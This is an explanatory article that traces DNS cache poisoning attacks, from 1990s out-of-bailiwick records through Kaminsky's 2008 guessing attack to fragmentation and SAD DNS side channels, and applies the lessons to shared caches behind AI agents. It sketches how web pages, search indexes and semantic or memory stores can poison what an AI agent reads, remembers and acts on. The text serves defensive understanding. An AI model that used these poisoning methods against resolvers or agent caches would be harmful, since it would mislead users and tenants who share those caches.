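# Lessons from DNS cache poisoning for shared caches that feed AI agents

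## How shared caches work in the domain name system and in AI agent systems

A cache stores copies of data so that a computer doesn't have to fetch or compute the same thing twice. A shared cache serves many people from one set of copies. The domain name system (DNS) is a distributed directory that turns names such as www.example.com into the numerical addresses computers use to reach each other. It depends on shared caches, and for more than thirty years attackers have found ways to put false entries in them. AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as search and code execution to carry out a task, now use shared caches of their own.

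DNS replaced a single file, HOSTS.TXT, which listed all host names and addresses. Every machine in the early network copied it from one central office. *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987), the standard that still describes the system's basic design, notes that the bandwidth needed to distribute a new version grew with the square of the number of hosts, because more machines each fetched a longer file. DNS split the list into zones, each controlled by its own organisation, and relied on local caches for speed. The design put access to information ahead of perfect consistency. Caches could hold somewhat old copies, and the source of the data set the limit on their age.

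### One lookup, step by step

When a user in an office types www.example.com into a browser, the user's computer asks a resolver for the site's address. A resolver is a server that looks up DNS names for many users and keeps the answers for reuse. An employer or an internet provider usually runs it. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) calls this server a "recursive resolver", because it pursues the user's question until it reaches a final answer.

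The resolver searches its cache first. If the cache is empty, it picks a server from a short configured list of root servers, which stand at the top of the tree of names, and sends it the question. The root server does not hold the address, so it returns a referral, a reply that names servers closer to the answer, in this case those for the top-level domain com. The resolver sends the same question to a com server and receives another referral, this time to the authoritative servers for example.com, which the domain's owner runs, or has someone else run, to give out its official records. One of these servers returns the address, and the resolver passes it to the user and keeps a copy.

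The answer is sent as a record, which has a name, a type (such as an address or a mail server), a class that is nearly always "internet", some data, and a time to live (TTL). The zone's administrator sets the TTL, which is the number of seconds anyone may reuse the record before fetching it again. In 1987 Mockapetris suggested values on the order of days for a typical host. A value of zero forbids caching. The TTL counts down while a copy sits in a cache. In one of the standard's examples, an authoritative server returns a record with a TTL of 86,400 seconds, or one day, while another server returns the same record with 1,777 seconds left. The second copy has been cached for about twenty-three and a half hours. Hoffman and Fujiwara point out that the TTL is only a maximum, that a cache's operator may discard records sooner, and that some servers ignore very short TTLs even though the standard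 advises against it.

An hour later a colleague types the same name. The resolver finds the record in its cache and replies at once, without contacting the root, com or example.com servers. It has also kept the referrals, so it can send a question about mail.example.com straight to the example.com servers. The saving grows with the number of users. If a thousand people each ask for the same name once an hour and the TTL is one day, the resolver handles 24,000 questions a day and needs to fetch the record only once. Mockapetris concluded that, in general, shared caches are more efficient than separate ones.

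A busy resolver has many questions outstanding at any moment, and most replies arrive as single packets with no lasting connection behind them. The resolver therefore needs some way to pair each reply with its query, and it uses two numbers. The transaction ID is a 16-bit number in the query that the reply must repeat, as Mockapetris (1987), in a companion document also titled *Domain names*, specified. The source port is the port number from which the resolver sends the query and on which it expects the reply. Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, set out the full test. A resolver accepts a reply if it

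- repeats a question that is still waiting for an answer,
- carries the matching transaction ID,
- comes from the network address to which the query went, and
- arrives at the address and port from which the query left.

In general the first reply to pass wins, and the resolver ignores any that follow, including the genuine one.

The original standard advised that a resolver "should be highly paranoid in its parsing of responses", but the four conditions only match replies to questions. They do not test whether the address in the record is correct, and meeting them is evidence of where a reply came from only as long as an outsider cannot work out the numbers.

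### Cache poisoning

Cache poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry stored in a cache so that others receive it. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attack methods, applies the term to web browsers and other applications as well as DNS, and notes that most software will treat the bad value as valid until the cache is refreshed.

Suppose an attacker gets a forged address for www.example.com into the office resolver, for instance with the guessing attack that Dan Kaminsky publicized in 2008. The CERT Coordination Center explained in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) that the resolver's clients then contact the wrong machines, and that web traffic and email can end up on systems the attacker controls.

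One forged record is enough to do this to the whole office because of the same features that make the cache efficient. The cache key, which the cache uses to match a new request to a stored entry, consists of the name, type and class in the question. It does not include who is asking, so everyone who asks the same question receives the same record. The resolver tests a reply when it arrives and does not repeat the tests later; in Mockapetris's algorithm, data already in the cache counts as good enough for normal use. Because a match ends the lookup, the resolver does not contact the authoritative server, which still has the correct record, and the domain's owner may notice nothing.

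The false entry lasts until its TTL runs out, and whoever forges the record sets the TTL. An operator can limit the damage by capping long TTLs, or by flushing the entry once they suspect a problem. In the office with a thousand users, one accepted packet with a one-day TTL could misdirect as many as 24,000 lookups. People who use a different resolver are unaffected, which makes the fault harder to spot from outside.

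Both people and machines depend on resolvers. Hubert and van Mook observed that applicants could by then get a security certificate for a website by answering a verification email, and that mail servers use DNS to route such emails. An attacker who briefly controlled the lookup could therefore get a certificate that would still make a false site appear genuine after the forged record had expired.

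### The stores behind an AI agent

Suppose a software company sells one AI assistant to both a hospital and an insurer. Each is a tenant, meaning one of several customers or organisations that use the same service. Neither tenant's staff should be able to read the other's documents or change the answers the other's staff receive. The line between them is a trust boundary, which separates parties who should not be able to read or change each other's data. Another trust boundary may run between the hospital's payroll office and its wards, and a third between the hospital and the unknown people who write the web pages that the assistant reads.

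A programmer at the hospital asks the assistant to repair a script that sends appointment reminders. Depending on how the vendor built the service, the request may use five kinds of store.

A **semantic cache** stores finished answers and is checked before the model runs, so that the service can reuse an answer when a new question is judged similar to an old one. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPTCache, the largest open-source version, works. The software converts the programmer's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts have nearby lists. It finds the stored questions with the closest embeddings and scores them again with a more accurate model. If the best score passes a threshold, 0.8 by default, the programmer receives the old answer and the main model does not run. Otherwise the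 main model writes a new answer, and the service stores it with the question.

Any user can therefore add an entry to the cache by asking something new, and anyone who shares the cache and later asks something similar may receive that entry. Most of the saving comes from reuse between people, since one person rarely asks the same thing repeatedly. Mockapetris made the same argument for shared caches. Entries can be conversational replies, database queries, program code or an agent's calls to other services, so a poisoned entry may lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong statement.

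**Saved memory.** If the semantic cache has no suitable answer, the assistant assembles a prompt, the text that the model will process. It may include notes from earlier sessions, such as that the hospital's scripts run on an old version of a language or that the programmer prefers short explanations. The user causes some of these notes to be written directly. The author of a document or web page may cause others indirectly, if the agent reads the text and records something from it. The notes are then available to the same user's later sessions, or to a whole team's if the memory belongs to a shared workspace. Saved memory is often not strictly a cache, because a note may be the only copy of its information. A DNS resolver can fetch a fresh record from an authoritative server, but there may be no such source for correcting a mistaken note.

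The prompt then goes to the machines that run the model, which may use a **prefix cache**, a store of the model's intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt. Many prompts to one assistant begin with the same long instructions from the vendor, and reusing the stored results avoids repeating that work. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with two short sets of instructions, for a code assistant and a translation assistant, that open with the same words. The server divides the text into blocks, reuses its stored results for the matching blocks at the start, and computes the rest. Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, include prefix caching, and OpenAI and Google's Gemini enable it by default for API customers. A related cache holds preprocessed images and other media.

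Ordinary requests write to a prefix cache as a by-product. Anyone whose prompt starts the same way and whose request reaches the same store can reuse what was written. Unlike entries in a semantic cache, these entries contain no finished answer. When the match is correct, reuse makes the reply cheaper and faster but should not change its substance.

**Search index or stored web page.** The model may search an index for the documentation for the hospital's messaging service. The index holds passages from web pages or internal documents in a form that is quick to search, often with saved copies of the pages. Anyone who can publish a page that the crawler collects can cause a write to a public index, and anyone who can add a file to an indexed folder can cause a write to the hospital's own index. Every person or agent whose search returns the passage then reads it.

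**Package or build cache.** Finally, the agent tests its repair. The script depends on packages, which are pieces of software that other people publish, and the hospital may keep local copies to avoid downloading them each time. It may also keep the results of earlier builds so that unchanged parts of a program don't have to be recompiled. A package's publisher determines what a genuine copy contains. The first job to download a package or complete a build step adds the entry to the cache, and later jobs read it, whether a person or an agent started them.

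### Four questions to ask of any shared cache

These stores have little technology in common. Wu, Ying and colleagues nonetheless found that the prefix, media and semantic caches follow one general pattern, in which software turns an input into a key, compares that key with the stored ones, and returns the stored value. DNS fits the same description, and the remaining stores are close enough for the comparison to be useful. For each of them one can ask:

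1. Who may write?
2. How does the software match a request to an entry?
3. What does it check before reuse?
4. Who shares the result?

In both DNS and a semantic cache, a user's question triggers a write to the cache. In DNS, the question only prompts the resolver to fetch a record, whose content comes from the domain's owner as long as the resolver's tests work. In a semantic cache, the question also goes to the model and shapes the answer that the service stores. An ordinary customer can therefore have some influence on an entry that other customers may receive, without forging anything.

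The typical answers on matching and checking also differ a good deal from store to store.

| Store | How a request finds an entry | Usual check before reuse |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | Same name, type and class | Time left on the TTL |
| Prefix cache | Same opening text, block by block | None beyond the match |
| Semantic cache | Similar meaning, as measured by embeddings | Similarity score; on some services, age |
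| Search index | Shared words or similar meaning | Rank among results; sometimes age |
| Saved memory | Same user or project, or relevance to the task | Often none |
| Package or build cache | Name and version, or a fingerprint of the build's inputs | A checksum, where the project has recorded one |

In DNS, a domain's owner knows roughly when an address will change and sets the TTL to suit. An answer in a semantic cache has no such owner, so the cache operator's settings determine how long it stays. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that GPTCache by default keeps 1,000 entries and then discards either the oldest or the least recently used, while Alibaba's cloud service removes an entry after ten seconds. Neither rule depends on how long the answer is likely to remain true.

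Who shares the result depends largely on what goes into the key. Wu, Ying and colleagues write the construction of a key as

k = H(S(d, m), id)

where d is the input, m is information about it such as an image's dimensions, S turns the two into a standard form, and H derives the key. The last term, id, is an optional label for a user or group. If the vendor leaves it out, the hospital and the insurer produce the same key whenever they submit the same input, and they share an entry. If the vendor includes it, their keys should differ even for identical text. A semantic cache can achieve the same separation by searching only among the tenant's own entries.

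The key in an ordinary DNS cache has no such label. This does little harm to confidentiality, because most DNS records are public and the correct answer is the same for everyone. Some organisations do give different answers to people inside and outside their network, an arrangement that Hoffman and Fujiwara list as "split DNS". With an AI assistant, the correct answer normally depends on who is asking. The hospital and the insurer need different answers to "when is the next staff meeting?", and the insurer should not see the hospital's.

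## False records from servers with no authority over a name

The four matching conditions apply to a reply as a whole. In the early 1990s, resolvers also stored records they had not requested from a reply that met these conditions, even when the records were about names unrelated to the question. Attackers who used this method did not have to forge a packet or guess a number. They needed their own domain, an authoritative server for it, and a question from the victim's resolver, which they could often trigger themselves.

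### Why a reply carries extra records

A DNS reply has one section for the answer, one for the names of authoritative servers and one for additional data. Some additional data is necessary. A com server that refers a resolver to ns1.example.com must also supply that server's address, because the resolver would otherwise need to contact ns1.example.com to find it. Engineers call such records glue. Other additional records only save time. Schuba's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Addressing Weaknesses in the Domain Name System Protocol* (1993), traced the weakness to this effort to save time, since servers could add whatever "could come in handy in future requests" and resolvers kept it.

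BIND, the widely used DNS server software, cached every set of records in a reply that it passed on. Paul Vixie, who maintained the software, blamed this "promiscuity" for most of BIND's bad reputation. Vixie (1995) wrote in *DNS and BIND Security Issues* that other servers could put almost anything in a response, whether or not it related to the query.

### An attack on remote login

The early papers dealt with logins, since the web barely existed. Berkeley's version of Unix let people log in without a password from a machine that the receiving computer trusted. The receiving computer saw only the caller's numerical address, so it looked up the matching name in DNS and checked that name against its list of trusted machines. But whoever controls a block of addresses also controls the records that map those addresses to names, so an attacker with such a block could give their own machine the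 name of a trusted one. Bellovin observed in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”* that this broke no rule of the protocol.

Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had demonstrated the problem in *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins*, which he wrote in 1990, according to Linux Journal, and released in 1995. Bellovin (1995) credited Mockapetris, the designer of DNS, with noticing the vulnerability first. Berkeley's programmers responded with a cross-check. After obtaining a name for the caller's address, the computer looked up the address for that name and compared it with the caller's. The second lookup went to the servers of the trusted machine's own domain, which the attacker did not control.

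To defeat the cross-check, the attacker's server answered the first query and added a false address for the trusted name. The resolver cached that address and used it to answer the second query, without contacting the real owner's server. Schuba implemented this attack on a small test network by modifying one name server. He gave the false record a TTL of five seconds, which BIND raised to its minimum of five minutes. After that, the cache held no trace of the record. The attack failed against a server that was authoritative for the trusted name, because such a server used its own data instead.

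Schuba then considered where to stop a false record. He could not rely on the sending server, since the attacker might run it, and he wrote that the receiving server had "no way of deciding what is reasonable to believe". He called this the central dilemma of the design. He was too pessimistic about the receiving server, because a resolver knows which part of the name tree it asked about.

### What BIND checked by 1995

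Vixie's 1995 paper lists the checks that BIND 4.9 introduced. Older versions did not even compare the name in the answer with the name in the question. Version 4.9 did, and it also tested whether the other records made sense in the context of the query. It kept additional data for less time and accepted less glue. It labelled each cached record with a level of credibility and the address of the server that sent it.

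One gap involved aliases, which are records that point one name to another. A server may legitimately answer a query about its own name with an alias to a name in someone else's domain, and an attacker's server could then attach false data about that second name. Vixie thought BIND could do no better without a change to the protocol, but he hoped to build a cache that would store additional data separately and use it only to complete the query that brought it.

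Another gap caused an accident without an attacker. BIND decided whether a name belonged to one of its own zones by examining the records stored at that name. The name arpa, which sits above all the address-to-name records, had none, so BIND treated it as outside data that anyone could supply. Someone mistakenly fed a root server some server records for arpa. That server passed them to the other root servers, which passed them to name servers everywhere, and soon nobody on the internet could turn an address into a name. The operators had to add proper records and restart the servers. Vixie concluded that the software should determine authority from the name alone, whether or not any data exists there.

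### The diversion of InterNIC's website in 1997

InterNIC was the official registry for domains such as com. Eugene Kashpureff ran AlterNIC, an unofficial rival. On 11 July 1997 Kevin Brintnall, an engineer at a small internet provider, told a mailing list of network operators that he had tried to visit www.internic.net and reached AlterNIC instead. Brintnall (1997) posted the offending entry from his resolver's cache. The entry carried the label for additional data, had nearly 41 hours left before it expired, and was shown with the address of the AlterNIC server that had sent it. The labels that Vixie had described two years earlier were enough to identify the source. Metzger (1997), in *what's up, AlterNIC?*, replied within the hour that upgrading to BIND 4.9.6 or 8.1.1 would make a server immune.

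Later that month Vixie (1997), in *how to protect name servers against cache corruption*, confirmed how the diversion worked. When a victim's server looked up a name in alternic.net, it queried AlterNIC's server, which included a false address for InterNIC in its reply. When asked why nobody had repeated such an easy attack, Vixie said that it "only works if you are willing to get caught". The attack exposed its source because AlterNIC's server had to answer a genuine query from its own address, and the false record sent visitors to AlterNIC's own page. Kashpureff didn't mind being identified because he wanted publicity, although Vixie believed the stunt had begun to backfire.

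That explanation fits Kashpureff better than it fits attackers in general. Schuba had already considered an intruder who first takes over someone else's name server, in which case the address in the cache leads to another victim. A short TTL would also have removed the entry long before most people thought to look.

AlterNIC found its targets through the published lists of authoritative servers, many of which also looked up names for others. Vixie suggested upgrading, and also using separate servers for giving out a zone's records and for looking up names. A server that only gives out its own zone's records never fetches anything, so it has no outside data to store. The root servers already ran this way. The drawback was that an organisation needed more machines.

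Spafford (1997), in *SNI-12*, recalled that he and Schuba had warned CERT, Sun, DEC and several others in 1992 by sending them the thesis, and had delayed publication for a year so that the recipients could fix their code. When CERT (1997) issued an advisory on 13 August 1997, attacks were under way, and both Sun and DEC reported in it that they were still preparing patches.

Ptacek (1997), writing in the same discussion as Vixie, maintained that the new version of BIND, 8.1.1, was still vulnerable to some variants of the attack. Vixie replied to such concerns that it validated records as far as anyone could without DNSSEC, the extensions that let a resolver check digital signatures on records.

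### The bailiwick rule

The bailiwick rule is that a resolver ignores records about names outside the answering server's authority. Suppose a com server has referred the office resolver to the servers for example.com, and the resolver asks one of them for www.example.com. Along with the answer come two additional records:

- An address for mail.example.com. The resolver may keep it, because the name lies within example.com.
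- An address for www.example.net. The resolver discards it, because the com server's referral gave this server no authority over example.net.

A record passes the test if its name is z, the zone for which the resolver chose the server, or ends in a dot followed by z. The dot is needed because notexample.com ends with the same letters as example.com but is a different domain with a different owner. The resolver takes z from the referral it followed, so nothing in the reply can enlarge the zone. For AlterNIC's server, z was alternic.net, so a record for www.internic.net would have failed the test.

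Discarding a record does little harm, because the resolver can look up www.example.net in the usual way if someone later needs it. When an alias points into another domain, the resolver should likewise keep the alias, discard any record supplied for the second name, and look that name up separately.

The rule lets a resolver accept some records from servers that have no authority over them. *Clarifications to the DNS Specification* (Elz and Bush, 1997) defines a server as authoritative for the records in its zone that do not belong to another zone further down. By that definition, a com server has no authority over the address of ns1.example.com. The resolver still has to accept that address, because it is the glue needed to follow the referral. The rule allows this because for a com server z is com, which covers every name under com.

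### Ranking records by credibility

Elz and Bush dealt with part of this looseness by ranking data according to its source. Data from a zone's own master file ranks highest, followed by data that another server copied from it, authoritative answers, the list of servers that accompanies an authoritative answer, glue from a zone file, non-authoritative answers, and finally additional information. An authoritative answer replaces a cached record that arrived as additional information, but not the reverse. A resolver must keep either the old set of records or the new one, and never merge them.

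A resolver also must not return the lowest-ranked records as answers to queries, though it may use them to find other servers. Without this restriction, users would receive records that the resolver never requested as though it had asked for them. Under this restriction, Brintnall's resolver could have stored the false address for www.internic.net without sending any visitors there.

### Records that pass the rule and still do harm

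*The out-of-domain NS registration attack* (Bernstein, 2000) describes a case in which every record comes from a server entitled to send it. Most of the machines that received Hotmail's email had names under law5.hotmail.com, and two of the servers for that zone had names in another company's domain, jsnet.com. An attacker registers a new domain under com and lists one of those two servers, ns1.jsnet.com, as its server, but gives the registry the address of the attacker's own machine. The com servers then publish that address. A resolver that looks up the new domain receives the false address and stores it if it no longer holds the true one. The bailiwick rule allows this because ns1.jsnet.com lies under com. When the resolver next needs a name in law5.hotmail.com, it may contact the attacker's machine and accept a false answer. Bernstein calculated that the attacker would have a 75% chance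 of receiving a given user's mail to Hotmail, and could raise it to 100% with more effort.

The ranking does not prevent this attack, because the resolver never returns the false server address to a user. It uses the address only to decide which server to query, which the ranking permits, and the machine at that address then replies with what looks like an authoritative answer of much higher rank. Bernstein described a possible attack and reported no victims, but the arrangement it exploits was not unique to Hotmail. In *Perils of Transitive Trust in the Domain Name System*, Ramasubramanian and Sirer surveyed DNS on a large scale and concluded that names' dependence on other parties' servers made the whole system highly insecure.

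The com servers in this case repeated exactly what a customer had told the registry, which had accepted the customer's information about jsnet.com. Bernstein therefore proposed that the registry list every server under a name inside the customer's own domain, so that an address supplied for the new domain could affect lookups only for that domain. Owners who already used the reserved names for something else would have to rename a few machines.

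### A repair in 2025

Thirty years after Vixie's paper, BIND's checks on unrequested records were still too weak. *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025), an advisory published on 22 October by ISC, the non-profit organisation that maintains BIND, said the software was "too lenient when accepting records from answers". An attacker could place forged records in the cache during a query and so affect later lookups. The flaw, CVE-2025-40778, affected versions from 9.11.0 to 9.21.12, and ISC believed that older ones had it too. ISC rated its severity 8.6 out of 10 and knew of no workaround short of upgrading. A team at Tsinghua University found and reported the flaw, and ISC knew of no attacks that had used it.

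The ranking is also under revision. In *Clarifications to the DNS Ranking Data*, a working draft from March 2026, Fujiwara and Toorop proposed replacing the 1997 scale with directives under which a record's source determines what the record may be used for. Their slides point out that the old scale assumes servers that mix zone files with lookup results, a combination Vixie advised against in 1997.

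### Making the right to write depend on the subject

Early BIND checked only whether a reply came from the server it had asked, so any server that passed could supply records for any name. The bailiwick rule limits each server to records for particular names. A shared cache of any kind needs a similar limit on each source, since being a legitimate source on one subject doesn't qualify it to write about another. Bernstein's case shows that the limit must apply wherever data enters the system, because a check at the cache comes too late if a trusted source has already let its own customers write about each other.

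The rule limits who can spread false records about a domain, but the domain's owner can still publish them and, in Bellovin's words, "digitally sign the trash". The original login attack was of this type, since the attacker controlled the records for their own address. Berkeley's cross-check was sound in principle because a claim that an address belongs to a trusted machine involves both the owner of the address and the owner of the machine's name, and the check sought confirmation from the second.

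A messaging supplier's web page is a reasonable source for the supplier's own documentation and a poor one for the hospital's payroll procedure. If the hospital's assistant reads that page and saves a note about payroll, it makes the same mistake as a DNS resolver that accepts an address for www.example.net from a server for example.com. A resolver can catch the mistake by checking whether the record's name ends in the server's domain, because every record has a name and every name has a place in a tree of recorded owners. A note in ordinary language has no such name or place, so the vendor would first have to label it with a subject and decide who may write about that subject.

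## Guessed replies, the 2008 Kaminsky attack and randomization

The bailiwick rule stopped attackers from using their own servers to supply records about other people's domains. To poison a resolver's cache, they then had to forge a reply that appeared to come from the right server. An off-path attacker, who can send forged packets but cannot see the real traffic, has to guess the numbers that the reply must repeat from the resolver's query.

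### The race to answer first

Suppose an attacker wants the office resolver to store a false address for www.example.com. The attacker gets the resolver to look up that name, which is easy for an employee or a customer of the internet provider. An outsider can often do this indirectly, for instance by causing a mail server to request the lookup. The resolver sends its query to a server for example.com and waits, typically for no more than a tenth of a second. During that time the attacker sends as many forged replies as possible, each with a different transaction ID. The attack succeeds if one meets all four matching conditions before the genuine reply arrives.

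Before 2008, three of the four conditions cost the attacker little:

- The attacker had chosen the question, so matching it was trivial.
- The reply had to come from the address of the right server, but a sender can write a false address on a packet unless the sender's network blocks it. Many networks still don't. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RebirthDay Attack*, cite a count from December 2024 in which more than 19% of networks let such packets out. Most domains had only two or three servers, so Hubert and van Mook expected an attacker to need two or three tries at most.
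- Most resolvers picked one source port when they started and used it for every query, and many always used port 53. An attacker could learn the port by making the resolver look up a name on a server that the attacker could watch.

That left only the transaction ID for an attacker to guess. Its 16 bits allow 65,536 values, so an attacker needs 32,768 guesses on average, and each forged reply is only about 80 bytes long. Some software apparently used just 14 of the bits, which cut the average to 8,192 guesses.

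Software faults made guessing even easier. Li and colleagues recount that researchers could predict BIND's transaction IDs in 1997, and that Amit Klein found similar faults in several DNS programs in 2007 and 2008. In 2002 another researcher, Sacramento, pointed out that BIND sent a separate query for every copy of a question it received. An attacker could ask the same question many times, and a forged reply then had to match only one of the outstanding queries. This is called a birthday attack, after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. A few hundred packets gave an even chance of success. Developers responded by merging identical questions into one query.

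Many people nevertheless thought that poisoning by guesswork was impractical, because an attacker who lost a race had to wait for the genuine record's TTL to expire before trying again. With a one-day TTL, that meant one attempt a day. *Unilateral Antidotes to DNS Cache Poisoning* (2012) describes the reasoning that popular names are nearly always in the cache, so an attacker would rarely get a chance at the names worth attacking. Hubert and van Mook calculated that an attacker who sent 7,000 forged replies a second against a record with a one-hour TTL would have a 10% chance of success in the first day and 50% after a week. That is not very safe, but a domain's owner could reduce the risk by choosing a longer TTL.

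### What Kaminsky saw

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, realised in 2008 that the TTL protects only names already in the cache. An attacker can ask the resolver for names that do not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver has no entry for these names, so each request makes it send a new query and opens a new race. When the attacker loses a race, the resolver receives only the real answer, that 1.example.com does not exist, and the attacker can try the next name at once.

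A false address for 83.example.com would be useless, since nobody visits it. Kaminsky therefore put the harmful data in a referral within the forged reply. *DNS-CPM* (Afek, Berger and Bremler-Barr, 2025) describes a version in which each forged reply includes glue that lists the attacker's address as that of the domain's own name server. Once the resolver accepts one of these replies, it sends its later questions about example.com to the attacker's machine, which can then answer for www.example.com and every other name in the domain. A genuine address for www.example.com might stay in the cache until its TTL ran out, but the resolver would then get the replacement from the attacker.

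The bailiwick rule does not prevent this, because the forged reply appears to come from a server for example.com and its records are about names within example.com. Ranking records by credibility does not help either, because the forged reply looks like an authoritative answer, and the list of servers in such an answer outranks the list in com's referral. Both defences depend on the resolver correctly identifying the server that sent the reply. The only evidence of the sender was a 16-bit number, which the attacker could now guess at as often as necessary.

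Engineers had known for years that the transaction ID was short. Keith Mitchell, then director of engineering at ISC, compared Kaminsky's discovery to the arrow hidden in the FedEx logo, which people cannot stop seeing once they notice it.

### The patch of July 2008

*Responding to the Latest DNS Threats* (Mitchell, October 2008) describes the response to the attack. Kaminsky contacted several vendors in February. They met in March, agreed on a fix and a timetable, and restricted access to the details so that patches would be ready before the public announcement. On 8 July, ISC, Cisco, Microsoft, Debian and others released their patches together.

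The patched resolvers chose an unpredictable source port for each query, so an attacker had to guess the port and the transaction ID together. The change required no changes to authoritative servers, but operators had to remove old settings that fixed the port. BIND's first patched versions were secure but ran slowly or unreliably on some systems, so ISC issued a second set.

The vendors had hoped to keep the details secret until Kaminsky's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. The details leaked on 21 July, thirteen days after the release, through what Mitchell called a blog "accident". Attack tools appeared within days, and real attacks began before the end of the month.

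Some resolvers already had the protection. Mitchell listed djbdns, PowerDNS and Unbound as "not immediately vulnerable". Daniel J. Bernstein, who described the Hotmail case, wrote djbdns, whose last stable release was in 2001. Hubert and van Mook say he was the first to implement random source ports in DNS and may have invented them. But djbdns did not merge identical questions properly, and Li and colleagues note that it was still open to birthday attacks in 2009.

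### How much harder guessing became

Hubert and van Mook's standard, also known as RFC 5452, gives a formula for the chance of a successful forgery. On 1 August 2008, while it was still a draft, Hubert (2008), in *the mathematics of kaminsky spoofing probability*, adapted the formula to an attacker who can start a new attempt as soon as the last one ends:

P_cs = 1 − (1 − D·R·W / (N·P·I))^(T/W)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
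|---|---|---|
| P_cs | Chance of at least one success | 50% |
| D | Identical queries the resolver has outstanding at once | 1 |
| R | Forged replies that reach the resolver each second | 7,000 |
| W | Length of one attempt in seconds, until the genuine reply arrives | 0.1 |
| N | Authoritative servers that the query might have gone to | 1 |
| P | Source ports that the resolver chooses from | 1 or 64,000 |
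| I | Possible transaction IDs | 65,536 |
| T | Length of the whole attack in seconds | To be calculated |

In one attempt, R·W forged replies arrive in time. Each is a guess at one of N·P·I combinations and has D chances to match, so the fraction in the formula is the chance that one attempt succeeds, at least while D is small. One minus this fraction is the chance that the attempt fails, and raising that to the power T/W, the number of attempts, gives the chance that they all fail. If the attacker must wait for a record to expire before each attempt, the number of attempts is T divided by the TTL instead.

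With a single port there are 65,536 possibilities, and 700 forged replies arrive during each attempt, so each attempt has about a 1.07% chance of success. The attacker needs 65 attempts for an even chance. A one-day TTL would allow one attempt a day, so this would take more than two months, compared with about 6.5 seconds using Kaminsky's method.

With 64,000 ports, each attempt's chance of success falls to about one in six million. Reaching a 50% chance then takes about 4.15 million attempts, or about 4.8 days of continuous traffic. The patch made the attack take about 64,000 times longer, but a determined attacker could still succeed. Hubert calculated that 50,000 forged replies a second would have a 64% chance of poisoning a patched resolver within 24 hours, using about 0.4 terabytes of traffic. He said these figures reflected "perfect spoofing" and expected real attacks to do worse, since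 some packets get lost. An operator might also notice the flood.

For a resolver with random ports, the formula is close to

P_cs ≈ T·D·R / (N·P·I)

as long as the result is small. W has dropped out. A faster authoritative server shortens each attempt, but it lets the attacker begin the next one sooner, so the total number of guesses hardly changes. The TTL has gone as well, and a domain's owner can no longer buy safety by raising it.

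An attacker cannot easily send 64,000 times as many packets, so most later attacks reduced the number of combinations to guess. One instead revived the birthday attack, which increased D.

### Address translators

Many networks use a network address translator, a device that lets their computers share one public address. It often replaces the source port on outgoing packets so that it can tell the computers' traffic apart. If it assigns ports in sequence or from a small range, it undoes the resolver's random choice of port, as Hubert and van Mook warned in their standard. Mitchell reported that the main makers of business equipment were supplying patches, but home broadband boxes would be harder to fix.

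*Off-Path Hacking* (2013) demonstrated a way to predict the ports of resolvers behind common translators. Man, Qian and colleagues explain in *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* that one such attack used a computer inside the network to occupy all but one of the translator's ports, which forced the resolver's next query to use the remaining port. They considered the danger limited because it does not apply to a resolver with its own public address. For a resolver behind a translator, the translator sets the final port, so the port is only as unpredictable as the translator makes it.

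### Fragmented replies

A reply that is too large for one packet travels as two or more fragments, which the receiving computer joins together. Only the first fragment contains the source port, the transaction ID and the question. A later fragment carries a 16-bit number that shows which packet it belongs to. An attacker can send a forged second fragment in advance, and if its number matches the genuine packet's, the resolver's computer attaches it to the genuine first fragment. The combined reply meets all four conditions because the fragment with the source port and transaction ID came from the authoritative server.

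*From IP to transport and beyond* (2022) dates the first demonstration of this to 2013. The attack reduced the guess from about 32 bits to at most 16, and to almost nothing where the attacker could predict the fragment's number. Afek and colleagues list versions that needed about 2,000 packets in 2013 and 64 in 2021, and others that needed a single packet. Signatures make replies longer and therefore more likely to be split, so signing a domain's records could make it easier to attack if resolvers did not check the signatures.

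The remedy was to keep replies small enough to fit in one packet. In 2020 DNS Flag Day, a joint campaign by DNS software makers and operators, recommended a limit of about 1,232 bytes. Every network that carries IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, must accept packets of 1,280 bytes, which leaves 1,232 after the headers. Ben-Simhon and Klein report in *DNS Cache Poisoning Like it's 2006* that the major authoritative server programs now avoid fragmentation, that Linux made fragment numbers harder to predict in 2021, and that RFC 9715 advises resolvers to drop fragmented replies. They consider this route of attack effectively closed for modern DNS operations. Avoiding fragmentation comes nearer to a complete repair than any other measure since 2008, because it removes the opportunity to bypass the hidden numbers rather than adding more of them.

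### Finding the port through a shared limit

In 2020 Man and colleagues showed that an attacker could find the port first and then guess the transaction ID. This reduces the search from 2^32 combinations, or about 4.3 billion, to at most 2^16 + 2^16, or 131,072. The attack became known as SAD DNS, short for "side-channel attacked DNS". A side channel is an indirect way to learn a secret from its effect on something observable.

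When a packet reaches a closed port, a computer normally returns an error message. It returns none if the port is open. A resolver keeps the port of a DNS query open only while it waits for the reply. Some resolver programs accept packets on that port from any address, so an attacker can find it fairly easily. Others accept them only from the authoritative server. An attacker can forge that server's address, but the errors then go to the server, where the attacker can't see them. However, Linux limited the total number of errors it sent to all addresses to about 1,000 a second. Each forged probe counted toward this limit unless it hit the open port. The attacker could then send one more packet from their own address and tell from whether an error came back if the limit had been reached.

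At 1,000 probes a second, searching all the ports takes about a minute, but the resolver changes its port with each new query. The attack therefore depended heavily on how long the genuine reply took, which hardly mattered in Hubert's calculation. The attackers lengthened that time by making the domain's authoritative servers ignore most queries. With permission, Man and colleagues used their own test domain to attack a working resolver that handled about 70 million queries a day. When the domain's server dropped 80% of queries, all 20 daytime attempts succeeded, taking 504 seconds on average. When it dropped half, 9 of 20 attempts succeeded within three hours.

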